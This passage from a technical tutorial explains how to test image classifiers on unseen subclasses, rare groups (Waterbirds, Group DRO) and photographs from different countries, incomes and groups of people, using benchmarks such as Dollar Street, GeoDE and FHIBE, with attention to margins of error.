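Relative accuracy, used earlier for ImageNet-R, is accuracy on the shifted test divided by accuracy on ordinary images. For Living-17, this is 58.2 / 92.4, or 63%. It helps compare models that start from different levels of accuracy. A weaker model that fell from 70% to 44% would lose only 26 points but keep the same 63% of its accuracy. A poor model can have a high relative accuracy, just as it can have a small drop. A model that fell from 70% to 49% would keep 70% of its accuracy and still make more mistakes on unseen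 subclasses than the ResNet-50, so both raw scores belong in the report. Santurkar and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on familiar subclasses usually had higher relative accuracy too.

Networks did about equally well on all superclasses when the subclasses were familiar, but the drop in performance on unseen subclasses varied widely between superclasses. This may be because some superclasses are broader than others.

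Results also depend on how subclasses are split between training and testing. Santurkar and colleagues made easier splits, in which training and test subclasses share a parent in the hierarchy, and harder ones, in which they come from separate branches. An easy split of dogs might put some terriers in each half, and a hard one might train on terriers and test on spaniels. The harder splits barely changed accuracy on familiar subclasses but considerably lowered it on unseen ones. The published margin of error for Living-17, about 2.4 points, comes from a single random split and doesn't cover this variation, so similar tests should draw several splits and report the spread.

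The network must also start from random weights, because pretraining on all of ImageNet would include the "unseen" breeds.

### What the human comparison can show

People already know what a papillon is, so they can't take the same test as the networks. If the instructions had named the group "dog", annotators could have answered from memory without looking at the examples. Santurkar and colleagues therefore left the two groups unnamed in the human test described earlier. Annotators saw 20 pictures from each group, all from the training half, and sorted 12 new ones.

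The annotators' small loss of accuracy on unseen subclasses was within the margin of error on Entity-30 and Living-17. For a fair comparison, the researchers also scored each network on pairs of superclasses, counting only which of the two it rated more probable. The best network, a DenseNet-121, was more accurate than the annotators on familiar subclasses but less accurate on unseen ones.

Annotators also did better on BREEDS superclasses than on those earlier researchers derived from the unrepaired WordNet, which suggests that the repair worked.

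These results are weak evidence that people generalise better than networks from the same examples. People can use what they already know even when the name is hidden, and anyone who sees 20 bloodhounds and Pekinese will think of dogs, including breeds that are not in the pictures. The comparisons were also mostly easy. The researchers paired each superclass with three others chosen at random, so a typical Living-17 question was closer to dog against butterfly than to dog against wolf. It is unknown how well people would do with all 17 groups at once.

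### Groups that are rare but present

When a group has at least some training images, a held-out set from the same source will usually contain a few too, and a tester can score the group directly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. With f for the model and P_g for the distribution of images in group g, it is

WGA(f) = min_g P_{(x,y)∼P_g}( f(x) = y )

In the earlier example, a model recognised 96% of poodles and 76% of terriers, so its worst-group accuracy is 76%. Its overall accuracy can't fall below 76% for any mix of poodles and terriers, because an average is never lower than its lowest component. This holds as long as the photographs within each group stay the same.

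Training can aim at the same target. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a smooth measure of error, over all training images. The minimax objective instead minimises the loss of the worst group:

f* = argmin_f max_g E_{(x,y)∼P_g}[ ℓ(y, f(x)) ]

Worst-group accuracy is noisy when there are many groups. NICO++, a collection of everyday objects in six kinds of setting, has about 350 combinations of object and setting, with 50 test images each. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on every combination, its lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 62% by chance alone. A report should therefore state how many groups there are and how many test images the smallest group has.

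### Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced the standard example, Waterbirds. The task, adapted from an earlier one, is to separate waterbirds from landbirds in images that a program makes by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The two types of bird and two backgrounds define four groups.

Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 (73%) show landbirds on land and only 56 (1.2%) show waterbirds on land. The other 1,241 show birds on water, most of them waterbirds. Landbirds therefore make up 98.4% of the training images with a land background, and a network can classify nearly all of those images correctly from the background alone.

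*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that a network trained in the ordinary way has an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%. The average weights each group by its share of the training images, so a network could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points.

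Other papers use the same name for a different average. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) averages over all test images, among which the unusual combinations are much more common than in training. The paper's network with ordinary training averages only 84.1%, even though its worst-group accuracy of 69.1% is higher than the one Jo and colleagues measured. An average for Waterbirds means little unless the paper states how it weights the groups.

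### Training for the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* also introduced Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, which pursues the minimax objective. The algorithm keeps a weight b_g for each group. After computing the loss on a group, it updates the weight and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1:

b_g ← b_g · exp(η · loss_g)

The network's next update counts each group in proportion to its weight. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 1.5. With a step size η of 0.5, the new weights are about 0.33 and 0.67. The second group now counts about twice as much as the first, and its relative weight keeps growing as long as its loss is larger.

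On Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% with Group DRO, 28 points higher than with ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.7%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, because Group DRO makes more mistakes overall if the deployment data has the same mix of groups as the training data.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but several methods try to do without these labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the training images by how clearly each resembles its own class rather than the most similar other class. Images that resemble another class are more likely to be ones where the shortcut fails. The method achieved an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. However, the figures for earlier methods come from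 their own papers, whose set-ups differ. *ProME* also still needs group labels for a smaller validation set.

### Four types of sub-population shift

Waterbirds combines several problems. To separate them, Yang and colleagues describe an image x by core features x_core, which define the class, and an attribute a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

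P(y | x) = [ P(x_core | y) / P(x_core) ] · [ P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core) ] · P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the object itself, which should be the same in training and test. The second is the extra evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the class is. Either of the last two can mislead a classifier when the mix of attributes and classes changes.

In Waterbirds, about 5% of training pictures of waterbirds have a land background, compared with 74% of all training pictures. Ignoring the bird's appearance, a land background therefore multiplies the estimated probability of "waterbird" by 0.05 / 0.74, or about 0.07. If background and bird were unrelated in the test images, this factor should be 1.

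| Type | Problem in training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one class | Most waterbirds are on water, most landbirds on land |
| Attribute imbalance | One value of an attribute is much rarer than another | 90% of dogs are poodles and 10% are terriers |
| Class imbalance | One class is much rarer than another | 95% of all images are dogs and 5% are cats |
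| Attribute generalisation | A value of an attribute never appears | No dog is a Dalmatian |

BREEDS tests attribute generalisation. Real collections usually mix the types, and Yang and colleagues class Waterbirds under the first three.

### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets: six of everyday images, three of chest X-rays and three of text. They trained more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random settings, chose the one that did best on validation data and repeated it three times.

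In the main comparison, the algorithms get no group labels, as is usual in practice. This excludes three of the 20, which can't run without such labels. Group DRO and similar methods treat each class as a group instead.

Algorithms consistently improved worst-group accuracy on datasets where the main problem was spurious correlation or class imbalance. On Waterbirds, it rose from 69.1% with ordinary training to 89.0% with the best method. Algorithms brought little improvement for attribute imbalance, and many did worse than ordinary training for attribute generalisation.

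To find out why, the researchers trained either the network's feature layers or its final classifying layer on balanced samples. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

| Type of shift | Balanced samples for the feature layers | Balanced samples for the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
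| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

When the training data has spurious correlations or class imbalance, ordinary training apparently produces usable features but weights them badly, and rebalancing the final layer corrects the weights. Balancing doesn't help when a group is missing from the training data, presumably because there are no images of it to give more weight to.

Living-17 is the clearest case of a group missing from training. The results summary gives average accuracy for it and worst-group accuracy for datasets such as Waterbirds.

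| Training method on Living-17 | Average accuracy | Worst superclass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| Group DRO, with classes as groups | 31.1% | 6.0% |
| Resampling by class | 31.4% | 6.7% |
| Retraining the final layer with class weights (best) | 33.1% | 9.3% |

Of the 16 alternatives to ordinary training, eight scored higher, three tied and five scored lower. The higher scores are doubtful evidence of progress. Resampling by class appears to gain 3.7 points, yet it leaves the mix of classes unchanged because all the classes in Living-17 are the same size. Differences that large must come largely from the choice of settings or from chance.

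The accuracies are also far below the 58.2% that Santurkar and colleagues measured with the same network design. Both groups trained from random weights, but Santurkar and colleagues made 450 passes through the training images, while the settings Yang and colleagues allowed amount to about 50 to 100. Shorter training probably explains part of the gap, and a method that looks useless on an undertrained network might do better on a fully trained one. The network with ordinary training was also badly overconfident. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 60 points on average, so low confidence would not have been a reliable warning of errors.

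A tester without group labels still has to choose which version of a network to keep. Averaged over the 12 datasets, choosing the version with the best accuracy on its worst class gave a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below that of the best possible choice. Choosing by overall accuracy gave one 10.2 points below. Most of the advantage of using worst-class accuracy came from datasets with unequal classes. On Living-17, the two gaps were 1.6 and 4.5 points.

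Raising a classifier's accuracy on its worst group can lower its precision, the share of its predictions of a class that are correct. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the method with the best worst-group accuracy raised it from 41.7% to 75.8%, but precision for the less precise class fell from 42.3% to 28.6%. A clinic that acted on every prediction of that class would face many more false positives, so Yang and colleagues advise against reporting worst-group accuracy alone.

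The images used for pretraining mattered as much as the algorithm. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and then trained in the ordinary way reached 51.2% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection raised this to 69.9%, and pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures raised it to 82.7%. A larger pretraining set does not always help, though, since encoders from two CLIP models scored only about 40%.

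### Choosing the mix of groups

Collecting more pictures of rare groups is an alternative to changing the algorithm, and the usual target is an equal number from each group. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether equal numbers are necessary. For each of four datasets, including a synthetic version of Waterbirds, they trained networks on 343 mixes of four groups. Their main score was adjusted accuracy, the unweighted average of the group accuracies.

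Many unequal mixes did as well as the balanced one, and some did better. The researchers' mathematical model, which treats each feature as normally distributed, gives similar results. In one example, the balanced mix has an adjusted accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixes reach at least 91.8%. A mix beating the balanced one in experiments is weaker evidence, because the best of several hundred noisy results will look good partly by luck.

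The mathematical model can also help choose which group to add to first. In a test on synthetic Waterbirds, Pan and colleagues repeated images of rare groups until the mix reached a target. Worst-group accuracy fell from 37.6% to 36.6% when the target was equal shares, but rose to 54.1% when the target was calculated from the model. They chose the starting mix because their theory predicted a large advantage there, so typical gains are probably smaller. The corresponding results for discarding images from common groups contain an error, because plain discarding is listed with an adjusted accuracy of 77.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%, and an average can't be lower than its lowest component.

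Every mix in the experiments contained some images of all four groups. The results can therefore help someone decide how many images to collect of a group already in the training data, such as terriers, but they can't replace collecting images of a missing group, such as Dalmatians.

### When the rare group itself changes

A small group may not represent its kind of object well. Fifty-six photographs of waterbirds on land can't include many species in many poses, so new photographs of waterbirds on land may look different. That would break the assumption behind worst-group accuracy that the kinds of photographs within each group stay the same.

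Jo and colleagues tested this by changing only the smallest group. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, and the task was to recognise blond hair. For blond men, they trained on photographs without glasses and tested on photographs with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%. An ordinary worst-group test would not have revealed this drop.

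In the Waterbirds version, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. With corrected labels, this change of species lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points, from 94.1% to 91.7%. Accuracy had appeared to rise from 90.6% to 91.7% because the original dataset wrongly counts three species of landbird as waterbirds.

Jo and colleagues extend Group DRO to allow for such changes. During training, the algorithm moves each image's features a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, and the network learns from the moved features. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training images in the image's group. In Waterbirds, it is therefore about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. On blond men with glasses, the method reached 72.1%, 12 points above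 Group DRO but 18 points below its own score without the shift.

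## Testing across countries, incomes and groups of people

Researchers choose which groups are missing or rare in the training data for BREEDS and Waterbirds, but a set of photographs gathered from the web can nearly omit whole countries without anyone intending it. The shopfront test described earlier found one such gap, where a model's error was twice as high in France as in North America. Broader tests use photographs of household objects from many countries and income levels, or photographs of people who differ in age, gender and skin tone.

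### Six recognition systems on Dollar Street

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs taken in people's homes to show everyday life at different incomes. Each photograph comes with the country and the household's monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used a version covering 135 classes and 264 homes in 54 countries. Removing abstract classes such as "most loved item" left 117 classes and 20,455 images.

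They tested six recognition systems. Five were cloud services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, as they stood in February 2019. The sixth was a ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, trained on public images. Each service had its own vocabulary, so a program could not just compare its answers with Dollar Street's class names. Human annotators looked at each photograph, its class and the system's five highest-ranked labels, then decided whether any of the labels matched the class.

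Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for photographs from the United States. All six systems did worse on poorer homes. For example, every one of them took a bar of soap in a Nepali home for food. (The paper's introduction says that the error rate was lower for the poorest homes, but this is a slip for accuracy.)

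The income result is more reliable than the figures for single countries. Each income group contains about 2,400 images, but the 264 homes are spread over 54 countries, which is about five homes per country. Each home supplied nearly 80 photographs on average, and those from one home share a camera, a style of furnishing and often the same light. One unusual home could therefore shift a country's score by several points.

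Equal numbers of images don't guarantee the same mix of classes, either. Suppose a test contains only refrigerators and stoves, and a model recognises 90% of the refrigerators and 60% of the stoves at every income. If refrigerators make up half of the photographs from rich homes but a fifth of those from poor homes, the model scores 75% on rich homes and 66% on poor ones. The nine-point gap comes from the mix of classes, not from how the objects look. Averaging the accuracies of the separate classes avoids this problem, as it does with ImageNet-R.

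All the annotators worked in the United States, so they may have been less sure what counted as a correct name for an unfamiliar object. DeVries and colleagues looked at examples and judged the effect to be very small.

### Separating income from country

Poor households are more common in poor countries, so a gap between incomes could be a gap between countries. To check, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis with photographs from India alone. India had the most images of any country, 2,221, which they divided by income into groups of about 200 images. Accuracy again rose with income, which differences between countries can't explain.

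With 200 images, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the Indian data give only a rough estimate of the income effect. The effect may also be due to something else that varies with income within India, such as whether the family lives in a city or a village.

DeVries and colleagues concluded that income and location both contribute. The Indian photographs support the conclusion about income. Showing that location also matters would require comparing homes with similar incomes in different countries. For example, a tester could compare households on $200 to $400 a month in India with those in Nigeria and Colombia, separately for each object class.

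### GeoDE and the region gap

For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to take new photographs of everyday objects. The dataset has 61,940 images in 40 classes, spread roughly evenly over six regions. Most of the images from each region come from three or four countries. In Africa these are Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and in the Americas they are Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. A GeoDE score for the Americas therefore gives very little information about how well a classifier works in the United States.

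The instructions asked for a well-lit, unblurred object that filled at least a quarter of the picture, so poor photography is a less likely explanation for a low score than it would be with pictures from the web. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked for classes that were likely to vary around the world, so the differences between regions are probably larger than they would be for a random list of objects. But contributors needed a phone and access to a paid task, which probably excluded many of the poorest households. The wording of a class also affected what people submitted. Few people submitted stoves until the researchers defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface, which leaves out clay and charcoal stoves.

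A simple summary of such a test is the region gap, the largest difference in a model's accuracy between any two regions. If A_r(f) is the accuracy of model f in region r, then

region gap(f) = max_r A_r(f) − min_r A_r(f)

The table shows accuracy for a CLIP model and for a model whose final layer the researchers trained on ImageNet photographs of matching classes.

| Region | CLIP | ImageNet-trained |
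|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8% | 69.9% |
| Americas | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| West Asia | 84.0% | 69.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| East Asia | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Africa | 78.7% | 62.7% |

Both CLIP and the ImageNet-trained model do best in Europe and worst in Africa. CLIP's accuracy falls from 85.8% in Europe to 78.7% in Africa, a gap of 7.1 points, and the ImageNet-trained model's falls from 69.9% to 62.7%, a gap of 7.2 points. Although the gaps are almost equal, an African user of CLIP sees 50% more errors than a European one, because the error rate rises from 14.2% to 21.3%. For the ImageNet-trained model the increase is only 24%, because its error rate is already 30.1% in Europe. A report should therefore list the accuracy for every region next to the gap.

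Gaps between regions can be much larger for individual classes than the average over classes. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but only about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. For someone building a kitchen app, the figures for stoves would be more useful than the overall gap of seven points.

### Whether regional differences exceed chance

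The region gap can never be negative, so chance alone makes it larger than zero even when a model is equally accurate everywhere. If a model's true accuracy is 82% in all six regions, a test with 100 images per region would typically show a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest measured accuracies. With about 10,000 images per region, as in GeoDE, the gap would be about one point, so a seven-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

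For a single class, GeoDE has only about 260 images per region, and chance matters more. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a resampling test to deal with it:

1. Take all the images of one class, such as fences, and note which ones CLIP classified correctly.
2. Ignore where the images came from and split them at random into six groups.
3. Calculate the accuracy of each random group.
4. Repeat this 500 times and find the range that contains 95% of the random accuracies.
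5. Check whether the accuracy of any real region lies outside that range.

In 31 of the 40 classes, at least one region fell outside the 95% range. Some of these are false alarms, because each region has a 5% chance of falling outside even if location makes no difference. With six regions per class, at least one would do so in about ten of the 40 classes. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a 99.9% range, which should produce less than one false alarm in total, and 21 classes still had a region outside it. Five hundred random splits are too few to estimate the limits of such a wide range precisely, but an error in those limits is unlikely to account for 21 classes.

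The test shows that CLIP's accuracy varies by region for many kinds of object. We can't determine from the test whether the objects, their surroundings or the labels cause the differences.

### Clay pots, English words and borrowed class lists

Some of the low scores on Dollar Street come from its labels. DeVries and colleagues noticed that a few classes describe what an object does rather than what it is. For example, images from poorer homes in the class "refrigerators" may show pots that keep food cool. A model that answers "clay pot" is right, but automatic scoring marks it wrong because the answer doesn't match the label. These scoring errors mostly affect images from poorer homes, so they widen the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes.

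Whether "refrigerator" is a reasonable answer for the clay pot depends on the use. Someone searching a photo album for pots would want to find it, but in a survey of how families store food, it belongs with the refrigerators.

*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) relabelled the objects in a newer version of Dollar Street by their function. This version has 38,479 images from 63 countries. A piece of charcoal in a Malawian home was originally labelled "toothpaste" because the family cleaned their teeth with it. Averaged across topics, the original label did not match the object in the picture about 38% of the time. This figure is approximate because AI models did most of the naming of objects and all of the comparing of those names with the original labels.

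The researchers then measured how well CLIP could find the images that belong to a topic. CLIP ranked every image by how well it matched a text prompt, and they kept as many of the top images as there were correct ones. Recall is the share of the correct images that were among those kept. With ordinary labels as prompts, recall was higher for richer homes. Prompts that described a function, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep", cut the gap between the richer and poorer halves by a median of six points. With SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, they cut it by 11 points.

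But the function prompts also lowered recall overall. A prompt about cleaning dishes, for instance, brought up cutlery and crockery. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from worse results for richer homes. Prompts that combined the name and the function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", were a better compromise because they markedly raised recall for poorer homes and slightly lowered it for richer ones.

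Language limits which classes a dataset includes. Most image collections started from a list of English nouns, and some household objects and kinds of clothing have no English name. Searching for an exact translation of a word can also return different pictures. DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and in Hindi, and the results looked clearly different. Nwatu and colleagues looked for the 100 rarest objects in their relabelled collection, such as calabashes and earthen pots, in the class lists of seven well-known datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes covered eight of them, GeoDE's 40 classes covered none, and 34 of the objects appeared in none of the seven lists.

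Testing a model trained on ImageNet also requires matching the new test's classes to ImageNet's. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked up each GeoDE class in WordNet and accepted every ImageNet class at or below that entry. "Backyard" and "toothpaste" had no match, so they left both out.

This matching can make the measured gap too small or too large. Leaving out objects that ImageNet lacks shrinks the gap by hiding failures on those objects, while labeling a clay pot "refrigerator" widens it by counting sensible answers as errors. Before trusting an income or region gap, a tester should read the list of matches and have people from the places concerned check a sample of the errors. If they accept many of the answers marked wrong, the tester should fix the labels before trying to fix the model.

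### Where training images come from

Unequal training data is the most obvious possible cause of these gaps. DeVries and colleagues used Flickr's location data to map the images in ImageNet and two other popular collections. Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia were heavily underrepresented relative to their populations.

The web images that CLIP and similar models train on rarely come with a location. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) estimated locations from the captions of three large English datasets. They sampled up to a million captions for each of 20 common subjects, including houses, kitchens, cars and flags. A language model picked out place names, looked up possible matches in a geographical database and chose a country, which resolves ambiguous names such as "Cambridge" (in England or Massachusetts). A separate classifier removed pictures that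 did not show the subject.

Among captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. The number of images from a country had a correlation of about 0.82 with the size of its economy. In one of the datasets, Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation with population was only 0.26.

These percentages describe less than half of the data, because 55–58% of the captions included no location. Locations are missing most often for the subjects that matter most on Dollar Street. In Re-LAION2B-en, 20% of captions about flags had no location, compared with 83% for kitchens and 85% for living rooms. A travel photographer in Kenya probably has more reason to mention the country than an American shop selling kitchen units. If that pattern is common, the real share of kitchen images that come from Africa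 is even lower than the estimate.

The mix of countries also depends on the language of the captions. South American countries made up 26.4% of the places named in Spanish captions, so a model trained only on English captions misses many images already on the web.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether skewed training data causes skewed accuracy by changing the training images of the ImageNet-trained model in the table above. They kept the total at 38,353 images but replaced 29,820 of them with GeoDE photographs from all six regions. Average accuracy on new GeoDE images rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the region gap halved from 7.2 to 3.6 points.

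Some of that improvement could come from training on photographs taken under the same instructions as the test images. The researchers checked this in two ways. First, they tested on Dollar Street, using the classes it shares with GeoDE. Average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%, although it fell for a few classes, including stoves (89% to 85%). Second, they added training images from one region at a time and compared the improvement there with that in Europe. Accuracy rose in both places, which suggests that the style of photography helped, but it rose more in the added region, so local images have some value beyond their style.

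### Training on 100 billion images

If rare objects appear somewhere on the web, a large enough collection should include them. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP-like models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so a model trained on 1 billion pairs went through each one about 100 times. Differences between the models therefore reflect the variety of the data rather than the amount of training.

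For Dollar Street, the researchers matched 96 topics to ImageNet classes, which left about 21,000 images. The table shows accuracy for their largest model, with gaps calculated from unrounded figures.

| Test images | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, under $200 a month | 32.3% | 33.9% | 34.1% |
| Dollar Street, $200–685 | 44.9% | 46.3% | 48.2% |
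| Dollar Street, $685–1,998 | 58.4% | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| Dollar Street, over $1,998 | 64.5% | 66.9% | 66.1% |
| **Income gap** | 32.2 points | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |
| GeoDE, Africa | 91.5% | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| GeoDE, Europe | 95.2% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| **GeoDE region gap** | 3.6 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |

Another table in the same paper gives error rates instead of accuracies. It also labels the two middle income bands "200–285" and "285–685", although its figures match the bands shown here.

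Training the largest model on a hundred times more data did not change its income gap on Dollar Street. The gap changed little for the two smaller models, narrowing from 32.5 to 29.0 points in one and widening from 29.7 to 30.4 in the other. Only the GeoDE results offer any clear support for Wang and colleagues' claim that more data reduces disparities, and even there the largest model's error rate in Africa remained about 1.7 times its rate in Europe.

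They also report large gains on "cultural diversity", but the biggest come from geolocalisation, in which a model uses a few examples to learn to guess where a photograph was taken. A model may recognise that a kitchen is in Burundi without being able to identify the stove in it. When the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, the largest model's accuracy on Dollar Street rose by 5.4 points for geolocalisation but only 1.2 points for naming objects.

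The 32-point income gap is about three times the one that DeVries and colleagues found in 2019, but the two gaps were measured differently, so the increase doesn't mean that models have become less fair. The older systems had five guesses, and people judged whether any of them fitted. The newer models had one guess, which a program compared with a matched ImageNet class. The income bands also differ. Income gaps are comparable only when they are measured with the same images, labels and number of guesses.

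Developers often filter training data with a CLIP model, discarding web images whose captions fit badly. Wang and colleagues found that this improved scores on standard tests such as ImageNet but lowered them on culturally diverse ones. The filter presumably discards pictures that CLIP itself fails to recognize.

*STAMP* (2026) introduces a score for predicting how well models will handle unfamiliar data and tests it partly on 1,600 Dollar Street images. Models with higher scores did better at all income levels, but the gains were still larger for richer households. The images covered only incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, so the test leaves out the poorest homes, where the earlier gaps were widest.

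*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models, which are language models adapted to give a probability for each label on a list. The researchers measured how strongly errors clustered on the map, then subtracted the clustering that remained after they shuffled the correct and incorrect results among the locations. Like GeoDE's resampling test, the shuffling shows how much of a pattern would arise by chance. On 17,798 everyday photographs, decision models with public weights were more accurate than models trained specifically for the task, but their errors were more clustered. Most of the photographs came from the United States, so the result is better evidence of uneven accuracy within one country than of a gap between rich and poor countries.

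### Tests with images of people

Comparisons between groups of people cover several tasks, and a result on one may not apply to another. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face. It used about 1,200 faces and relied on annotators' labels. According to *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), the main result was that the programs did significantly worse on women than on men, and on darker skin than on lighter skin. DeVries and colleagues add that error rates were substantially higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Because the audit tested only face analysis, it doesn't show whether a model recognises an object such as a guitar equally well regardless of who is holding it.

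FACET contains about 32,000 images of 50,000 people in 52 classes, such as guitarist, doctor and backpacker. Each class also exists in the full ImageNet collection, so testers can score many models without retraining them. They can also use the images to evaluate segmentation and detection, which involve finding each person in the picture.

The annotators recorded how people looked rather than how they would describe themselves. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone on the ten-tone Monk scale. Each chose at least two neighbouring tones, because lighting can change how skin looks in a photograph, and the dataset keeps all their choices. Annotators also recorded whether the person seemed to be under 25, between 25 and 65, or over 65, and whether their appearance was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neither. They could mark an attribute as impossible to determine. Gustafson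 and colleagues found differences between groups in classification, detection and segmentation.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. The participants all consented to this use and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin type. They reported skin type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which was designed to predict sunburn.

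| | Gender Shades | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of group labels | Annotators | Annotators' perceptions | The people shown |
| Recognition tasks | None | Naming the kind of person; detecting and segmenting people | Detecting and segmenting people |
| Face analysis | Guessing gender | None | Finding faces; labelling parts of a face; checking whether two faces match; reconstructing and sharpening faces |
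| Other tasks | None | None | Estimating body pose |

Across FHIBE's eight tasks, models more often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people with Asian ancestry, and worst on people aged 50 or over, people with darker skin and people with African ancestry. Individual models could differ sharply from this pattern. One face detector did worst on men with light skin and African ancestry, and another did worst on men with medium skin and European ancestry (going by pronouns and skin type).

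The detailed labels sometimes reveal a more specific cause of errors than the group. Face detectors did worse on people who use "he", and baldness was an important reason for one detector. Programs that compare two faces did worse on people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variation in hairstyles. A developer could respond by training on more hairstyles, which is more precise than collecting more pictures of women.

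Person detectors did better on people with lighter skin in FACET's images, but on people with darker skin in FHIBE's. The two collections define skin tone differently, but Xiang and colleagues also found differences in pose and in how much of the body was visible. When they compared only images with most of the body in view, one detector showed no statistically significant difference by skin tone. This supports their explanation that pose and visibility contributed to the opposite results, though a real difference is also harder to find in a smaller set of images. Neither collection alone is enough to determine whether skin tone affects detection.

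Xiang and colleagues also tested CLIP on whole scenes, which is closer to ordinary image classification. CLIP was more likely to label a scene "rural" if the person in it had African or Asian ancestry. Those people may have taken more of their photographs in rural places, so a better test is to hide the person and keep the scene. Hiding the person made CLIP more accurate on indoor scenes and less accurate on outdoor ones, and the effect was strongest for people with African ancestry. CLIP was apparently treating the person as a sign of an outdoor scene.

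### Why small groups mislead

All these comparisons depend on how many images each group has. For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points on 100 images and about 2 points on 2,000. The difference between two groups is less certain than either group's score. If a model scores 80% on 100 images from one country and 72% on 100 images from another, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so there may be no real difference.

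Dividing people by several attributes at once makes groups very small. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin type, with a median of nine images each. As with the many small groups in NICO++, chance alone produces extreme scores. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on each of 100 groups of nine images, it would score 100% on about 13 of them and 56% or less on about nine. When Xiang and colleagues compared combined groups, they therefore kept only those with at least ten people and required stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grew.

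The margin of error depends on the number of people as well as the number of images. FHIBE has about six images per main participant, and a detector that misses someone's face in one picture may well miss it in the others. At the extreme, if all six images succeed or fail together, 2,000 images give only as much information as 333 independent ones, and the margin grows from about 2 points to more than 4. The same applies to photographs of the same home in Dollar Street. Resampling people or homes, each with all their photographs, is a safer way to calculate the margin than resampling single photographs.

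It is best to work out the sample size before collecting images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 75% accuracy, a tester needs about 1,100 independent images in each group. GeoDE's photographs cost $1.08 each, so two groups of that size would cost around $2,400. Pictures of people are much more expensive. Sony AI paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318, or roughly $30 per usable image before legal work and quality checks. At that price the same two groups would cost about $66,000, so a tester with a limited budget should choose a few important comparisons in advance and collect enough images for those.

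## Checking whether the model was trained on images like the test

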